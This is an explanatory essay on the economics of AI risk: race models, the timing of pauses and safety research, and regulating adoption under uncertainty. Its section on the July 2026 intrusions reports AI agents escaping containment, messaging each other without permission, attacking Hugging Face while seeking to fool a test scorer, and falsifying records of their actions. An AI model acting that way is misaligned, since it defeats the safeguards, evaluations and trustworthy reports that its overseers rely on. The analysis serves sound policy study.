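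*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed and can each choose when to stop permanently. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, although a rival that continues will take some of them. The danger comes from development and ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race always ends. The last firm stops when the percentage gain in profit from further progress is no larger than the hazard rate.

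Suppose a firm's profit rises by 10 percent for each year it advances and falls by 8 percent for each year its rival does. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points each year. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop after one year, when the hazard equals their joint gain of 2 percent, and the total risk would be 1 percent. Without an agreement, each continues until the hazard reaches 10 percent, which takes five years and brings the total risk to 22 percent.

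Multiplying all profits by ten would not change either date, because the firms compare a percentage gain with a probability. So firms that care only about expected profit do not become more cautious as they grow richer, unlike the people in the models of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

Late in the race, each firm would like to stop if its rival did, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would continue whatever the other did. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Aschenbrenner also came to doubt that governments would cooperate, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him in 2024 calling the hope for an international safety treaty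 "fanciful".

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, both may wait for the other to stop first. With very long delays, they may race until a disaster is certain. With short enough delays, they stop, though somewhat later than they would with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. In a simplified version, low trust makes a race to disaster certain, while high trust makes it unlikely that two rational firms race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can hurt, because it encourages a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

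Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that when one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its rivals should also slow down. But society can't wait until it is richer to pay for monitoring and enforcement, because firms need to be able to verify that their rivals have stopped before the race becomes too dangerous.

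## When safety research must be done to protect against the danger

Safety research, like monitoring, has to produce results before the danger arrives. In the two-period example, people could buy complete protection the moment they needed it, but research takes time to build knowledge. A society that became ten times richer overnight could hire far more researchers but would still have to wait for their findings. The best time to pay for research therefore depends on how much danger still lies ahead when the findings arrive, as well as on how much people would miss the money.

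### Early and late work

In 2014, Ord examined how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. Some work is better left until later, because distant problems are hard to foresee and people may prepare for the wrong ones. But work with many steps that must be done in order needs an early start. Ord also favoured early work on setting the direction of the field, improving skills and attracting more people, and recommended more of all three over the decade to 2024.

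Starting early can make a large difference. If every trained researcher can train one more every two years, starting with one researcher ten years before the danger arrives produces a group of 32 by then, while starting two years before produces only two.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a sceptic who would postpone most preparation for advanced AI, leaving nearly every problem except alignment to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) once it is aligned. Even on this view, alignment cannot wait, because without it there would be no safe AI to solve the other problems.

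### When to stop waiting

Delay gives researchers more time, but it also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared a one-off risk at deployment, which falls as research advances, with a constant hazard from everything else. The chance of surviving both is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)),

where b is the background hazard and p(t) is the risk of deploying the AI at date t. Waiting pays as long as it raises the chance of a safe deployment, 1 − p, by a larger percentage each year than b. If research lowers p at a steady yearly rate d, the best moment comes when

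p = b/(b + d).

Suppose the deployment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by about a tenth each year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, society should wait until the risk is about 1 percent, which takes some 30 years. With a background hazard of 0.5 percent a year, it should wait only until the risk is almost 5 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

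Binder also warns that selfish people would accept more risk. Someone who has a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying and expects a safe AI to end ordinary mortality should use 2.5 percent for b. The threshold is then 20 percent, so this person would deploy the AI immediately. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because some people would deploy sooner if the risk were lower.

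*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies similar reasoning to delay in general. Delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all other threats combined. Otherwise, delay tends to raise the total, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies.

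In Binder's formula, the AI does no harm before deployment, and safety improves simply because time passes. Gan's paper on risk ceilings drops both assumptions. In its model, the AI is dangerous throughout development, and the laboratory must choose how much computing power to give to safety.

### How safety knowledge builds up

Gan follows one AI laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power to build stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and the upper half of the capability range takes only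 the last three months.

The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where the bracket contains the state and step hazards at capability F and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the basic version knowledge never fades, so a method learned on today's model gives the same proportional protection against all later ones.

At the usual 5 percent share, S grows by 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. More computing power helps, but with sharply diminishing returns:

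| Share of computing power for safety | Speed of learning (usual = 1) | Months needed to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

A laboratory that devotes no resources to safety still learns something about it by studying the models its customers use. Devoting twenty times the usual share to safety less than triples the usual learning. A laboratory that put everything into safety for the last three months could do little more than halve the hazard by the end. The argument for paying later is weakest here, because waiting makes each dollar cheaper but does not shorten the time that research takes.

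The table assumes that learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. If research also sped up as total computing power grew, later safety work would be more productive. Gan also tests this version and finds that delay late in development is then more useful.

### The value of a month's pause

Suppose the laboratory stops improving its models for a month and afterwards develops them exactly as it would have done. During the pause it gains σ of knowledge, which removes about that fraction of the hazard still ahead, A. But the current model stays in use for an extra month and adds its own hazard, w. The net saving is approximately

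v = σA − w.

Gan's main scenario, with its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, has a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The monthly hazard begins at 0.0047 and climbs to 1.20 by month 18, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. The following table applies Gan's formulas to a pause at the usual safety share:

| Month when the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month's learning (σA) | Added by waiting (w) | Net saving |
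|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. After month 15.9 a pause is harmful, because the model in use is already dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the laboratory moves the idle computing power into safety research, a month's pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

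Longer pauses at the start reduce the risk much more. A twelve-month pause, with the idle computing power used for safety research, removes 89 percent of the later hazard and adds only 0.011 to the cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits. The cumulative hazard falls to 0.16 and the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent.

These figures are not independent evidence that pausing works. Besides the 75 percent, they rest on a second judgement by the AI Futures Project: that a government cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety share and no growth in computing power, and then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The answer is the 8.3 percent a month used above. Anyone who doubts the 40 percent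 has the same reason to doubt the value of a month. (Gan also discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft.)

The timing depends less on these judgements. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, A and w would shrink in the same proportion, and a pause would become harmful on the same date. The date also depends little on how sharply danger rises towards the end, which is Gan's own assumption. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the capability range, a pause at the usual safety share would become harmful shortly before month 15.

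Early safety work also has an advantage when development never pauses. In Gan's earlier paper on allocating computing power, shifting more of it from customers to safety early on, rather than shifting a constant share throughout, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

### The case for doing the extra work later

Safety research may improve as models do. Researchers could use stronger models as assistants, and what they learn from weak ones may not apply to their successors. Gan includes both possibilities, by letting research become three times as productive by the end of development and letting half of any early knowledge fade over the same period. The laboratory again pauses for 12 months and gives the idle computing power to safety:

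| Research productivity at the end (start = 1) | Early knowledge that lasts | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Neither change alone gives much reason to wait. With both, the best time to start the pause moves to the middle of the 18 months, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points. A later pause produces better and more durable knowledge, but leaves the earlier months less protected.

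The case for waiting is stronger if development is slower. If development takes 36 months at full speed, the best start with both changes is month 26, and waiting lowers the risk from 31 to 25 percent. A shorter pause also favours a later start. If productivity triples and knowledge lasts, the best start for a one-month pause under Gan's formulas is around month 10, but this improves on an immediate start by only about half a percentage point. Better research matters less to a 12-month pause because a year of learning already removes most of the hazard.

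In all of these cases, the laboratory spends its usual 5 percent on safety from the first day and postpones only the extra year of work, so none of them supports leaving safety research until later.

### Pausing at the last step

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes a stronger case for a late pause. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cut mortality to the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving people an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where p is the risk of extinction. This holds for any risk up to about 97 percent.

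The acceptable risk is much lower if people can wait for safety to improve. They should then launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. This is Binder's threshold with ordinary deaths in place of the background extinction hazard. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

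| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the wait. The wait is short when progress is very slow, because people would die before it helped them, and also when progress is very fast, because they soon have the safety they were waiting for.

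Bostrom then lets the speed of safety progress vary. Before the advanced system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess how their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can probe the system itself and use it as an assistant. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

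Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens during the pause. In Bostrom's main calculations, the finished system does no harm until someone launches it, so the only loss from a month's delay is the usual deaths, about 0.2 percent of the population. In Gan's model, using the month-17 system for another month carries a 17 percent chance of catastrophe. Research would have to be more than three times as productive as usual to justify that month. A late pause is therefore attractive if the developers can study a powerful system while keeping it securely contained. Otherwise, they need to do much of the safety research before building it.

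Bostrom accepts that the world may become more dangerous as such systems approach, for example through new biological weapons, and concludes that late pauses should be short. He also warns that pausing too early may leave people unwilling to accept another pause when it would help, and that a ban in one country may move the work to less careful developers. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to pause, because this kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at no more than a few months.

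In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Part of the dispute is about whether to count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom appears to have replied, in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not defend this narrow standpoint as correct but thinks it may form part of a more plausible view. Counting future generations makes a large difference. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent for people alive today, compared with 1 percent for a planner who cares only about humanity's survival and faces a background hazard of 0.1 percent.

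### When the research achieves nothing

If safety research teaches nobody anything, slower development only gives dangerous models more time to do harm. Gan calculates how several policies would then change the 75 percent chance of catastrophe:

| Policy | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Cut the share for building stronger models from 50% to 7.7% | +5.4 points |
| Allow AI research only with models that are 21 months old | +16.8 points |
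| Pause for 12 months at the start | −4.7 points |
| Pause for 12 months from month 15 | +7.7 points |
| Move computing power from customers to safety, without slowing development | none |

The rule about older models does the most damage because it slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

The early pause lowers the risk because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This effect does not depend on safety research. Waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, and the faster finish removes 0.201. The result holds only if the speed of an advance does not affect how dangerous it is. If rapid advances are more dangerous, unused computing power becomes a threat, which Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both worry about.

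It also depends on computing power growing at a fixed rate, whatever the laboratory or the government does. Gan makes the same assumption in two companion papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), on competing laboratories, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on agreements between countries to pause. In practice, a long pause might discourage investment in chips, and the laboratory would then resume with less computing power than it has in the model. A limit on the share used for research could instead encourage the laboratory to buy more chips to restore its speed.

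Slowing down can help even if safety research is less productive than in the main scenario. At a quarter of that productivity, the 7.7 percent limit combined with a 25 percent share for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 15 percentage points, but at one-hundredth, the same policy raises it by almost 5 points.

### Limits on danger and delay

Several people have proposed slowing AI to make time for this work. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slower progress could buy a year or two for alignment, for testing, and for research into what happens inside AI models. The AI Futures Project lists four options for the United States:

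- a temporary pause in improving the strongest models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research;
- a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old;
- a cap on the danger from each company, such as a 1 percent existential risk a month.

The group estimates that the country in second place would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. To allow a longer pause, it has also proposed that the United States and China pause together. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group's "Plan A" would stop work on the most advanced AI for a couple of years, while the world built more data centers and kept benefiting from existing models. The reporter, Reed, thought the plan read a little like a fairy tale because it required so much cooperation.

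Gan asks when a government that acts alone can both cap the monthly danger and limit the delay. In the scenario, the cap is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together and the delay limit is 12 months, so development may take up to 30 months in all. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the cap, so the hazard has to halve about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

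One policy, learning first and developing later, works if productivity is above 69 percent of the assumed value, a somewhat higher threshold. The laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety for a year, while that power quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

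Under this policy, customers receive no AI services for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years of services but only 13 percent of the value of the first five, because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later. If the government can be sure that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, the version of this policy with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning at the start. The five-year loss is then 4.1 percent, again with a risk of about 8 percent. Slower development increases these losses. If development took 36 months even at full speed, the 13 percent loss would rise to 43 percent.

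The cap alone does not keep the risk low. A company could stay at the limit of 4.9 percent a month for all 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe would then reach 77 percent. The risks in these examples are low because the company builds up knowledge early, which keeps the hazard far below the cap for most of the period.

The government also has to choose which uncertainty to accept. If it fixes the shares of computing power, it knows when each model will arrive but not how dangerous the model will be. If it slows development to enforce the cap, it limits the danger but not the delay. The delay would rise from 12 months to 25 if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, and to 52 if it were a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, or how much of what researchers learn will still protect people from stronger models,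 though Amodei argues that today's models have made the research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

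## Learning about the danger before adopting the technology

The government in Gan's model knows how dangerous each AI model would be without safety research, but not how productive that research is. Real governments know neither. If they will know more about the danger in a few years, and if adopting AI is hard to undo, they have a reason to wait even when adopting it now looks worthwhile on average. Waiting lets them decide after they have learned more, a benefit economists call *option value*.

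### Adopt now, or wait and see

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 60 in each period, for a net loss of 50 per period. We ignore discounting and assume that society cannot abandon the technology after adopting it.

Adopting the technology immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would favour adopting it over never doing so. But if society will learn by the second period whether the technology is harmful, waiting and then adopting it only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 10, or 9. Waiting gives up an expected gain of 4 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 5 in the second.

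Waiting is better only if adoption is irreversible and society can learn about the danger without using the technology:

| Can society stop later? | What reveals the harm? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Time or use | 13 | 9 |
| Yes | Only use | 13 | 4 |
| No | Time or use | 8 | 9 |
| No | Only use | 8 | 4 |

If society can stop using the technology later, it can adopt it now and drop it after one bad period. If only use reveals the harm, a society that waits learns nothing about the harm by the second period. In intermediate cases, waiting exposes a harmful technology with probability λ. Waiting is then worth 4 + 5λ, so it beats immediate adoption only if λ is above 80 percent.

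### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster strikes at a random date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity. They assume proportional damage because misuse draws on the same abilities as good use. For example, an AI that writes better can also produce more convincing disinformation. Some sectors can go back to the old technology after the disaster, and others cannot.

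In the simplest case, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The sector's yearly output is Q_N with the new technology and Q_O with the old one, and these outputs grow at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that a disastrous technology reveals itself, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the loss if the sector cannot switch back, where D is the yearly damage as a multiple of output.

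The probability μ falls with every year that passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year, η is one half, and damage ranges from one to five times output in different sectors. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. The table fills in the years between from their formula:

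| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is disastrous | Best share of sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The technology that improves faster spreads more slowly because a year's delay loses only one year of extra output, while a sector that adopts too early may suffer the damage forever, and the damage grows with the technology. If damage is three times output, a trapped sector loses the equivalent of about 143 years of current output when the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 1,000 years when it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology does start to spread slightly earlier, because its advantage over the old one builds up sooner.

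This result reverses when the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces. Sectors would then keep using it even after a disaster, and faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The result also doesn't extend to the growth rates that other models project for AI. The planner is risk neutral (θ is zero), so total welfare becomes infinite if growth reaches the discount rate of 4 percent. As growth approaches that rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero, because the future becomes so valuable that no delay matters.

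In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In his model, society discovers harms mainly by using AI. In the version he presented at a conference in 2024, he calls the alternative, in which knowledge arrives with time alone, "lab learning". He argues that it works for products such as drugs, which behave much the same in a trial as afterwards, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. An AI tutor might demotivate students at first and help them later, and a laboratory test would miss the later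 benefit.

His planner chooses how widely to use AI in the first of two periods. If the technology is harmful, using it at a tenth of full scale does a tenth of the damage and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm. With the numbers from our example, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the probability of harm were below 17 percent. If adoption is reversible and use reveals the harm, the limit rises to 29 percent, because a planner who expects to lose in the first period may still gain from learning whether the technology is harmful.

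When adoption is irreversible, a trial can be worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 19 percent. Two formulas in the conference version give higher limits, of 40 and 23 percent, but they do not match the model's payoffs. At 18 percent, the best trial is 46 percent of full scale. Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, as it does in the other model. At a 10 percent probability of harm, the planner would start at 90 percent of full scale.

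The disagreement is about whether society can learn what it needs to know without using AI widely. Both assumptions are plausible for some harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves list learning through early adoption as a topic for future work. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he distinguishes from catastrophic risks. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends running more small experiments to find the harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

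### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, society learns some things as time passes and others as a firm scales up its technology, which is irreversible. What society learns in one way may change how it interprets what it learns in the other. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares more about the gains, or less about the harms, than society does.

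The proposed solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. That path sets a cap for each date, which rises or stays the same as evidence comes in. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.

This policy guarantees that society's expected welfare is at least as high as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the firm privately knows and however strongly it favours the gains. This holds because a firm keen on the technology will stay below the cap only if it has learned something bad or is holding back in case bad news arrives. The harms hurt society more than the firm, so society benefits at least as much as the firm does from this caution.

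In our example, suppose waiting lets the regulator detect 90 percent of harmful technologies. The regulator's best plan is to allow no use in the first period and full use in the second if it has found no harm, which is worth 8.5. If the firm can privately detect the remaining cases, it will stay out when it finds one, and the total rises to 9. No firm covered by the guarantee can reduce the total below 8.5. But a firm that knows early that its technology is safe still has to wait, so the policy can lose the gains from earlier use.

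Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, no other policy provides this guarantee without later giving the regulator a reason to abandon the policy. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), deals only with learning through use. It recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

"Worst case" here refers to what the firm knows and wants, not to how dangerous the technology is. The regulator still has to judge that danger with ordinary probabilities, so the policy does not avoid the problem of choosing without reliable ones. The model also has only one firm, so rivals cannot push each other to the cap.

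### If the first clear signal is the catastrophe

All three models handle damage that society survives. An abrupt and total catastrophe causes different problems for each of them.

Gradual adoption works in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because a disaster harms only the sectors that use the technology. If AI in one sector could cause human extinction, keeping it out of the other sectors would not limit the loss. Society in the model can also learn about the danger from the disaster itself, which can strike when hardly anyone uses the technology, and then avoid the technology. No one would survive extinction to learn from it, so the information would have to come from research or from smaller accidents.

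The problem is worse for Gans's argument, because a trial is useful only if small harms come first and predict the large ones. A danger that appears only above some level of capability would not show up in a trial below that level. A trial above that level could be fatal, in which case being able to reverse adoption would not help.

A period without harm can also lead a planner to underestimate the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would eventually cause extinction, and an 80 percent chance that a dangerous AI would first cause smaller, visible harm. If several years pass without such harm, the chance of extinction falls to about 2 percent. But if half of all dangerous AIs would give no warning, and the 80 percent chance applies only to the other half, it falls only to about 6 percent, and further years without harm could never bring it below 5 percent. A planner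 who wrongly applied the 80 percent chance to every dangerous AI would underestimate the risk almost threefold.

The adaptive speed limit is the most robust, since its guarantee holds for any pattern of learning. If scaling up reveals nothing about the danger until it is too late, the regulator's own best path is slow and the cap stays low. But the regulator has to know that a year without harm is then little evidence of safety. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and society had learned a great deal from building them. Their reasoning is weak unless serious dangers show signs early.

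### The intrusions of July 2026

A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated, had exchanged messages without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents appear to have been looking for ways to fool the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test.

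OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". It partly fits Gans's account, because people discovered a harmful tendency by running the system, the damage was limited, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. But a signal helps only if people recognise it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance, testing resumed, and the attack followed within days. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

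Later warnings may also be harder to detect. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. In her personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra doubts there will be another warning this clear before it is too late, because future agents could hide their activity better. She considers the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover, though some readers asked how the remaining steps would happen.

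To update the probability of extinction after the incident, we would need to know how much more likely such an attack is in a world where AI eventually causes extinction than in one where it does not. If it were twice as likely, a 10 percent estimate would rise to 18 percent, and if it were equally likely, the estimate would not change. Nobody knows this ratio, so we can't use the incident to work out that probability. The attack shows that agents can coordinate against their instructions, but not that they would try to kill people or could do so.

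The evidence on the incident is also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, studied about a week of activity and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Outsiders would need access to the models and the training data to find out how often such behaviour occurs in training, as METR explains in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even if people had some warning of this danger, they may not have any warning of others.

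### Waiting to adopt and waiting to pay for safety

The case for waiting to adopt AI depends on learning about its dangers in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this knowledge arrives over time without anyone doing research. But someone has to research a danger that ordinary experience doesn't reveal. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 9 if research reveals the harm. If nobody does the research, waiting is worth 4, which is less than adopting immediately and the lowest payoff of any option except never adopting.

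Safety spending is also irreversible, since society can't recover the money if AI turns out to be harmless. But society could lose far more by adopting a dangerous technology, so it generally shouldn't wait for evidence before spending on safety. In the example, research turns out to have been unnecessary nine times out of ten, but it is still worth buying at any price up to 1, a tenth of what a safe technology yields in one period, because society can't otherwise know which case it is in. Option value does favour delaying expensive protection against one specific danger if cheap research will soon show whether that danger is real.

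Early safety work can also shorten the wait. If it lowered the damage in the example from 60 to 50, adopting immediately would be worth 10, more than the 9 from waiting. Gans similarly argues that the more a planner invests in limiting harm, the less the planner needs to learn before adopting, whether by trials or by delay. He also favours early funding for alternative AI designs, because by the time harms appear, the dominant design may be too entrenched to replace.

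In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe over time as researchers and lawmakers find remedies. They assume that remedies may come more slowly when the technology is at a large scale, which gives the regulator another reason to hold it back. How quickly remedies are found depends on time and the technology's scale, but not on spending. In practice, a speed limit, like a pause, only gives researchers and lawmakers time to find them.
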